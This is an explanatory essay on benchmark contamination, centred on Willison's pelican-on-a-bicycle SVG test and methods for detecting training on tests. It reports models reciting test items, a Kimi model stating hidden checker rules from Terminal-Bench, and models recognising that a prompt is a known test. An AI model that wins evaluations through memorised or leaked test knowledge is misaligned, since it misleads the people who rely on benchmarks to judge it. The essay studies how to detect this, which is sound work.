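The researchers also checked whether the newer models had simply memorised test questions. The usual way to score two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, is to see which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had almost no advantage when tested this way. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, with lettered options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Leaked questions and answers should have helped with both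 formats, so most of the advantage seems to have come from practice at multiple choice.

Those models are old now, but later work supports the remedy. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without first training each model for each benchmark. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Training raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time, up from about 76%.

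The choice of training examples can affect the result, however. When Wang and Heckel trained one small maths model on 1,000 examples from different collections, its accuracy on a maths benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on the collection. Accuracy varied by less than 1% with their own method, which trains the model on the test questions without the answers.

Nobody seems to have applied the remedy to pelicans. Researchers could do so fairly easily with open models. They could use Chen and colleagues' method to train each model to draw, leaving out pelicans and bicycles, and then ask all of them for a pelican riding a bicycle. If a model's lead disappeared, it had probably come from earlier drawing practice. Outsiders can't do this with the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because they don't have the weights. The adjusted scores also wouldn't show which model draws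 best now, whatever the reason, which is what most users want to know.

### How the pelican lost its link to general ability

For the first year, better models drew better pelicans. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their much larger drawing test. The models' rankings matched their general reputation, especially for coding, and the researchers concluded that SVG drawing is "a reliable indicator of broader model competence".

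Their own experiment shows that a high drawing score can predict general ability only as long as nobody has trained a weak model to draw. After training, their small Qwen model scored above DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model. It also narrowly beat every model they tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a measure of whether another model could correctly answer questions about the pictures. These results don't show that it had become a better general model than Claude. The researchers hadn't tested whether drawing practice improves reasoning, and listed that as a question for later work.

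Willison judged in July that the link was "mostly severed" because of a similar mismatch: GLM-5.2 had beaten stronger models. He was judging a few pictures by eye, but his later posts support the same conclusion. They include scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several benchmarks into one index. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, well above the 38 for the preview of Mistral Large 4, but their pelicans were about equally good.

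The link has held up better among models from the same company. Mistral's previous large model scored 9 on the index and drew a pelican that Willison called terrible. Among Google's models, Carbon scored 60, Neon 61 and Hydrogen 54, and Willison liked Carbon's pelicans best and Hydrogen's least. We would expect this pattern if companies differ in how much they train for drawing, because models from the same company probably had similar practice. Willison still finds it interesting to compare releases from the same family, but the link doesn't always hold there either. GLM-5.4 came out two versions after GLM-5.2, and its pelican was "not great".

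Besides drawing practice, another possible reason for the break is that people now use models largely as agents, which run tools and work through long tasks. Willison says the pelican test's biggest limitation is that it doesn't measure this kind of work at all. A company could greatly improve its model at such work without changing how it draws, so the link would have weakened even if nobody had trained on SVG. We therefore can't use the broken link to tell which companies trained on SVG.

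### A useful skill or a misleading sign?

Training on material similar to a test is normal practice, and some researchers publish methods for it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes choosing pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. The selected documents were only moderately similar to the questions, so the method mostly finds related material rather than copies of the test. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, was more sceptical in his review of 2025. He joked that training on the test set had become a new art form, and described teams building training tasks that closely resemble those in the benchmarks.

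One argument for allowing this training is that the model really can do the task. Web designers use SVG for icons, diagrams and animations, so a model trained to draw these is more useful to them. If a silly test persuaded Google to improve this skill, the test did some good. Willison himself gave the Gemini team "top marks" for its video, because he wants companies to show what their new models can do that older ones couldn't.

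Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics, which were held in Mexico City at 2,340 metres. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban such training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers think a ban would also be unworkable for language models, because nobody can reliably detect training on the test task. They would rather give every model the same preparation.

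The objection is that few people cared about the pelican for its own sake. A model that trains on SVG does draw better, but viewers may take the drawing as a sign that it also writes better software. The same problem doesn't arise when a runner trains at altitude to get faster in Mexico City, because the race is only meant to find out who is fastest there.

Both arguments can be right, because they are about different claims. How a model learned to draw doesn't affect whether it draws well, but its pelican shows that it is smarter than the last model only if its drawing improved along with everything else.

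The usefulness argument also depends on how broad the training was. If Google had trained Gemini only on animals and vehicles, the skill would have little use outside tests like Willison's, since hardly anyone needs a picture of a giraffe in a tiny car. The evidence suggests that the training was broader. In Tom Gally's collection of odd scenes, an earlier Gemini drew the best steam engine for a prompt about a butterfly inspecting one, and Willison has since had Gemini 4 Argon draw an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars.

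Google mostly makes the first kind of claim. It advertises animated SVGs as a feature, and customers can check that the feature works. But in its announcement of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google calls the model "a step forward in core reasoning", then lists the SVG animations under the heading "Intelligence applied". A reader would naturally think that the drawings got better because the model reasons better. That may be partly true, since the model spent more than five minutes thinking before it drew Willison's pelican. But if special training on drawings accounts for most of the improvement, the heading gives the wrong impression, which one sentence about the training would have corrected.

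## Other evidence: recalled details, dates, private prompts and open training data

Comparing pelicans with drawings from similar prompts wouldn't show whether online discussion helped every model, or whether a company trained its model on drawing in general. Testers can also look for details that a model could only have learned from the test, compare models from before and after the prompt became public, use private prompts, or search published training data.

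### Reciting the next questions

The clearest sign of exposure is a model writing out parts of a test that weren't in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the November 2026 study in which Baidu's ERNIE model recited nearly all of HumanEval, looked for this in four base models, which have had pretraining but not the usual post-training. A base model continues whatever text it gets, so the researchers turned off the signals that normally stop it after it answers a question. They then compared everything it wrote after its answer with the rest of the test.

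An item counted only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options and the correct answer. Differences in capitalization and spacing didn't matter, but paraphrases didn't count. The table shows how much of each test the models reproduced.

| Test | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 73.8% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
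| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.1% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 14.4% | 13.8% | 12.6% | 12.7% |

In one case, ERNIE answered an OpenBookQA question and then wrote 15 more, 14 of which matched test questions completely and appeared in the same order as in the test. People who discuss a test online usually quote only a question or two, so the order suggests that the model had trained on the test file or a copy of it, rather than only on commentary.

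Accidental training on the test could easily explain the HumanEval results, since the test is on GitHub. This is less plausible for GPQA, whose creators ask people not to post its questions online, though copies may have leaked anyway.

The WinoGrande results probably don't show that the models saw the test in training. The test's sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, such as one about which surgeon gets the easier cases and another about which gets the harder ones. A model shown one sentence can write the other without having seen it before, which would explain why all four models got about the same result.

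A low result doesn't rule out prior exposure either. ERNIE recited only 6% of HumanEval+, a revised version of HumanEval with its own reference solutions, though it had evidently seen most of the problems. The revisions were enough to prevent an exact-match test from detecting this.

Someone could adapt the method to the pelican by giving a base model the first lines of a drawing that Willison has published and checking whether it continues with the same coordinates. Coordinates are often round numbers, so a few matches would mean little. If a model that had never seen the file guessed each number correctly one time in five, it would get three in a row once in 125 attempts, but 12 in a row only about once in 244 million. A long match would therefore show that the drawing was in the training data, but not that it had helped the model, especially if it was one of the bad drawings from 2024.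 Outsiders can't run this test on most leading models, because the companies don't release the base versions.

### Rules and colours that weren't in the prompt

The reasoning of post-trained models can reveal earlier exposure to a test. The same researchers repeated an earlier audit of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks for agents. Programs check the results, sometimes against rules that the instructions leave out. One task asks for four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't say how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers had Kimi list its instructions, the list included all four vocal ranges from the hidden check.

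K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks while solving them normally, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers got the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3. A judge model did the counting. A well-informed model could guess some of these rules, since harmony textbooks give typical vocal ranges, but K3 could presumably have made many of the same guesses. In the original audit, K3.1 also kept applying a hidden rule after the auditors edited the task to contradict it, much as a model that has memorised a riddle can miss a change in the wording.

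Skill alone is a poor explanation for getting so many unstated rules right. Exposure to the checking programs or training on the tasks is a better explanation, and either could have happened whether or not anyone intended to raise the score.

An example from Google's Gemini looks more like an effect of online discussion. In the ARC-AGI puzzles, the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. People see coloured squares, while language models get a digit from 0 to 9 for each square. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on one puzzle included "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC uses those colours for those digits, but the testing software includes no reference to ARC or colours.

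This is unlikely to be luck, because a model that knew ARC's ten colours but not their numbers would guess the numbers of two given colours correctly only one time in 90. The colour numbers used by computer terminals wouldn't explain the match either, since there 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

The puzzle files contain only digits, so Gemini must have learned the colour names from something else, such as the code that displays the puzzles, people's explanations of them, or worked solutions written for training. The organisers publish 400 of the tasks for practice, so knowing the colours isn't a sign of cheating, nor is it enough to solve a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues believe that exposure to ARC material is raising scores but can't say by how much. ARC Prize (2025), which runs the test, had earlier written that this was happening "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell".

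### A model that recognises the pelican

Willison (2026), in *Claude Haiku 5.5*, reports a similar clue for his own test. He ran the prompt on Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's fast, cheap model, at its highest effort setting, and the reasoning began "This is the classic pelican-on-bicycle SVG test". A year earlier, a small Qwen model had described the request in its reasoning as "oddly specific and completely unrealistic", according to a log posted by simonw.

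Haiku's remark shows that the model had come across the test. It fits online discussion slightly better than targeted training, because rewarding a model for good pelicans wouldn't in itself teach it that the prompt is a classic. But a company that trained for the prompt would probably also have the online discussion in its data, so the remark doesn't rule out targeted training. A mention of Willison's name would be equally inconclusive.

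The remark also doesn't show that recognising the test improved the drawing. Haiku 5.5 drew a good bicycle frame at every setting except the lowest, where it took only 7 seconds, compared with over 5 minutes at the highest. This suggests that working out the picture mattered more than recalling one, though Willison seems to have generated only one drawing at each setting.

To measure the effect of recognition, testers could add "This is a well-known test of AI models" to prompts for both pelicans and flamingos. If both drawings improved, the model would seem to produce more careful work when a prompt is identified as a test. Willison took a simpler approach and asked Haiku for an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars, since remembered pelicans would be little help.

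If a model doesn't mention the test, we can't conclude much. A model can use something it has learned without writing it down, and some companies show users only a summary of its reasoning. The Qwen model had only about 4 billion parameters, so it may have trained on discussion of the pelican and retained none of it.

### Letting the model choose the bird

Another way to look for exposure is to ask a model to draw a bird on some kind of transport and see whether it chooses a pelican and a bicycle. The Model Bias website's creator tried this in July 2026. The models chose bicycles most often, but the website's creator attributed this to a general preference, because models also tended to choose bicycles when asked for a means of transport without a bird.

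An advantage of this test is that nobody has to judge the quality of a drawing. But it needs the right comparison, because a model may often draw pelicans and often draw bicycles without connecting the two. Suppose a model makes 200 drawings, of which 20 show pelicans and 100 show bicycles. If the choices are unrelated, we would expect about 10 pelicans on bicycles (200 × 0.1 × 0.5). If there are 18, the model has probably learned to connect them, since chance would put at least 18 of the 20 pelicans on bicycles only about once in 5,000 tries.

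A connection like that would be good evidence that a model had been exposed to the test, but not that it draws better as a result. A company could also have trained a model for the test without creating that connection, because if every training example asked for a pelican by name, the model might never learn to choose one unprompted.

Castillo's grid of drawings may contain an accidental example of the same thing. A Hacker News commenter noticed that when GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro drew an animal "on a plane", most of the animals stood on top of the aircraft, but the otters sat in window seats. "Otter on a plane using wifi" is a well-known test for image generators, created by the business professor Ethan Mollick. The models may have learned from discussion of that test how an otter on a plane should look. But some of the raccoons also sat inside, and each model drew each animal only three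 times, so this is weak evidence at best.

### When one company's pelicans start to look like another's

Willison has used the style of a pelican drawing to guess which company made an unnamed preview model. So a sudden change in style probably means that something about the training changed too.

The clearest case is the change in Z.ai's pelicans. GLM-5.2 drew its pelican on a cyberpunk bicycle, while GLM-5.3's pelicans resembled those from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Willison called the change "pretty stark" but did not say what caused it.

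It could come from training on those companies' outputs, from similar training methods or from training on the same web pictures. A new model design is a less likely cause, because GLM-5.4 was Z.ai's first model to run the same group of layers several times for each token, and its pelicans still looked like GLM-5.3's.

Testers could narrow this down by checking whether the resemblance extends beyond pelicans. They could show people unlabeled drawings by several companies' models, both of pelicans and of subjects that nobody has posted about, and ask them to match each drawing to a company. If people mistook GLM-5.3's pelicans for OpenAI's but not its other drawings, pictures of pelicans on the web would be the likely source. If they also mistook its armadillos and steam engines, training on OpenAI's outputs would become more likely, though similar training methods could have the same effect.

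In any case, a shared style is weak evidence of cheating. If Z.ai had used other models' drawings of many subjects, it would have copied some pelicans without aiming at Willison's test. The change also didn't clearly improve GLM's pelicans, though we might expect it to if the company had been training for the prompt.

### Before and after October 2024

Castillo's regression couldn't distinguish a boost that all the models shared from the difficulty of the scene itself. Models trained before the prompt became public can help, because the scene was just as hard for them but they can't have learned from the discussion. We can compare how far the famous prompt is ahead of or behind similar prompts in older and newer models:

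B = (F₁ − S₁) − (F₀ − S₀)

F is the average score on the famous prompt, and S is the average score on similar prompts. The 0 means models trained before October 2024, and the 1 means models trained after it. Here is an example with invented scores.

| | F | S | F − S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 1.9 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Newer models | 3.9 | 4.0 | −0.1 |

The pelican scores below average in both groups, so the newer models' scores alone would give no reason for suspicion. But its score has risen by 0.4 points relative to the similar prompts, and every newer model could share that gain.

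Castillo's results could provide the newer models' half of such a comparison. If the pelican on a bicycle also ranked around 42nd of the 48 combinations for older models, a large shared boost would look unlikely. If it ranked last for them, some boost would be plausible.

Someone would have to make new drawings with the older models. Willison tested 16 models on the pelican in October 2024, but not on Castillo's other 47 combinations. Companies have since retired many of their older models, but people can still download open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024.

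The comparison has several weaknesses. Early drawings were so crude that a judge might give nearly all of them 1 or 2, which would shrink the differences between prompts. Ranking the drawings against each other would help. Also, once models can place a bicycle's pedals and frame correctly, difficult scenes may improve faster than easy ones, and the pelican would then rise in the ranking even if its fame had no effect. The fairest comparisons are therefore with scenes that were as difficult as the pelican for older models. Newer models also spend longer thinking, which probably helps most with intricate subjects, so turning thinking off where possible would make the comparison fairer.

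The online discussion may have improved the comparison drawings too. Complaints about the bicycle frames in pelican drawings could also help a model draw a heron on a bicycle, so comparing the two would understate the discussion's effect. The comparison set should therefore include scenes without birds or bicycles.

Release dates are only a rough guide to what is in a model's training data, because some models released in 2025 had little or no data from after October 2024. If fame caused the improvement, results for the pelican prompt should start to improve relative to those for similar prompts only in models with later data, and should improve more as the discussion grew. If this relative improvement began before October 2024, something else was at least partly responsible.

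Even a clear boost could come from either commentary or targeted training, since both became possible at the same time. For the car wash riddle, the dividing date is 15 February 2026, and the similar prompts could be CORE-100's questions about objects that have to be at the destination.

### Secret prompts and new ones

If a model does well on a prompt that has stayed secret, it can't have learned from online discussion of that prompt or been trained on it specifically, but it may have practised on similar tasks. Chollet and colleagues think such practice affects results on ARC, where models may do well on hidden puzzles partly because they have trained on so many similar public ones.

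Testing a closed model reveals the prompt to the company that runs it, so ARC has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. The organisers use the "semi-private" set to test commercial models and say its tasks could leak. They keep the other set fully private and use it to score a contest in which entrants submit their programs. The fully private set therefore can't be used to test closed models, which are the ones people most want to check.

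Many companies say they don't train on prompts sent through their paid programming interfaces unless the customer agrees. That should make leaks less likely, but outsiders can't check whether the companies do as they say. Running an open model on your own computer avoids the problem because the prompts aren't sent to a company.

Readers also have to trust the tester. They can't tell whether a secret prompt was as hard as the famous one, whether the tester changed it between models, or whether other secret prompts gave less interesting results. The tester can partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic hash of each prompt in advance. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, so when the tester later reveals the prompts, anyone can check that they match.

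An outsider could work out a short prompt from its fingerprint by testing guesses. With 1,000 animals and 200 vehicles, there are only 200,000 versions of "Generate an SVG of a ... riding a ...", and an ordinary computer can fingerprint them all in about a second. The tester can prevent this by adding a long random string to each prompt before fingerprinting it. Once the tester reveals the prompts and strings, readers can check that nobody changed the prompts and judge how difficult they are, but they can't tell whether the tester reported every attempt.

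For its first few weeks, a new public prompt can be almost as good a test as a secret one, and anyone can repeat it. In autumn 2026 Willison began asking models for an animation in which the city of Yonkers stands up as a giant robot and stomps around New York. He tried the prompt first on Claude Fable 5.2, the next day on Gemini 4 Carbon, and within weeks on GPT-6.2. Those models had probably finished most or all of their training before he published it. He thought Fable and Carbon handled the transformation better than either version of GPT-6.2. Later models may have been trained on online discussion of the prompt.

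### Searching the training data

If a developer publishes its model's training data, as the Allen Institute does for Olmo 3, outsiders can check directly whether the data includes discussion of a prompt. They can search for the exact prompt, then for pages that mention both a pelican and a bicycle. They also need to read a sample of the results, because a model would learn very different things from a complaint about a drawing, a complete SVG file and a children's story about a cycling pelican.

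A search of only part of the training data can easily miss documents about a test. Suppose researchers search a random 1% of the documents and find nothing about the test. If the full collection had 300 relevant documents, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the researchers could be fairly confident only that there were fewer than about 300.

Finding the discussion in a model's training data shows only that it was available to the model. Researchers have to compare copies of the model trained with and without the discussion to find out whether it had any effect. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* combined a search with extra training, but for benchmark problems rather than a viral prompt.

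Olmo 3's main web collection ends only about two months after Willison published the pelican prompt, so it isn't ideal for measuring how well known the prompt is. But its older pages could help check his guess that no SVG files of pelicans on bicycles were online when he published it. If a search found several good ones, even the drawings from October 2024 would be weaker evidence of skill than they seemed.

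The model is better suited to studying the car wash riddle. It was released before the riddle went viral, so researchers already have a copy trained without the discussion. They could train a second copy further on car wash threads and a third on unrelated forum text as a control. Adding the threads at the end of training would probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary exposure.

The results would apply most directly to Olmo 3. If a thread is in Common Crawl, other companies could have used it too, but their filters may have removed it. GPT-6 is also much stronger than Olmo 3, so the same thread could affect it less if it can already solve the riddle, or more if it learns better from its training data.

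### Updating the odds

We can use Bayes' rule to combine several observations, since no single one is conclusive. We start with a probability for each explanation, multiply it by how likely each observation would be if that explanation were true, and rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose a new model draws an excellent pelican. Its reasoning refers to the prompt as a classic test, and a careful comparison finds no clear gap between the pelican and similar prompts. The possible explanations are skill (including skill from drawing practice in general), contamination through commentary, and targeted training. We treat these as alternatives by asking which one was the main cause of the drawing's quality. All the starting probabilities and likelihoods in the table are invented.

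| | Skill | Commentary | Targeted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that the reasoning mentions the test | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Probability after the mention | 45% | 45% | 9% |
| Chance of no clear gap | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Probability after both observations | 62% | 35% | 3% |

For the mention, we multiply 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for skill, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for commentary and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for targeted training. Dividing each by their sum, 0.53, gives the third row. Commentary is now as likely as skill, but the comparison with similar prompts then makes skill more likely than commentary again.

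A clear gap would have changed the result a lot. The chance of seeing one is 100% minus the figure in the fourth row, which gives 10% for skill, 50% for commentary and 80% for targeted training. The final probabilities would then be 13%, 65% and 22%, in the same order. Commentary would be the most probable explanation, even though targeted training makes a gap most likely, because commentary started with a higher probability than targeted training and fits the mention better.

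We can multiply the chances like this only if the observations are independent once we assume a particular explanation. If the model mentions the test in ten drawings, for example, we can't count that as ten independent observations, because a model that recognises the prompt once will probably recognise it again.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. Someone more suspicious might start with 20% for skill, 30% for commentary and 50% for targeted training. After the mention and the comparison that found no gap, their probabilities would be about 30%, 50% and 21%. They would still disagree with the first person about the most likely explanation, but both would think targeted training much less likely than before.
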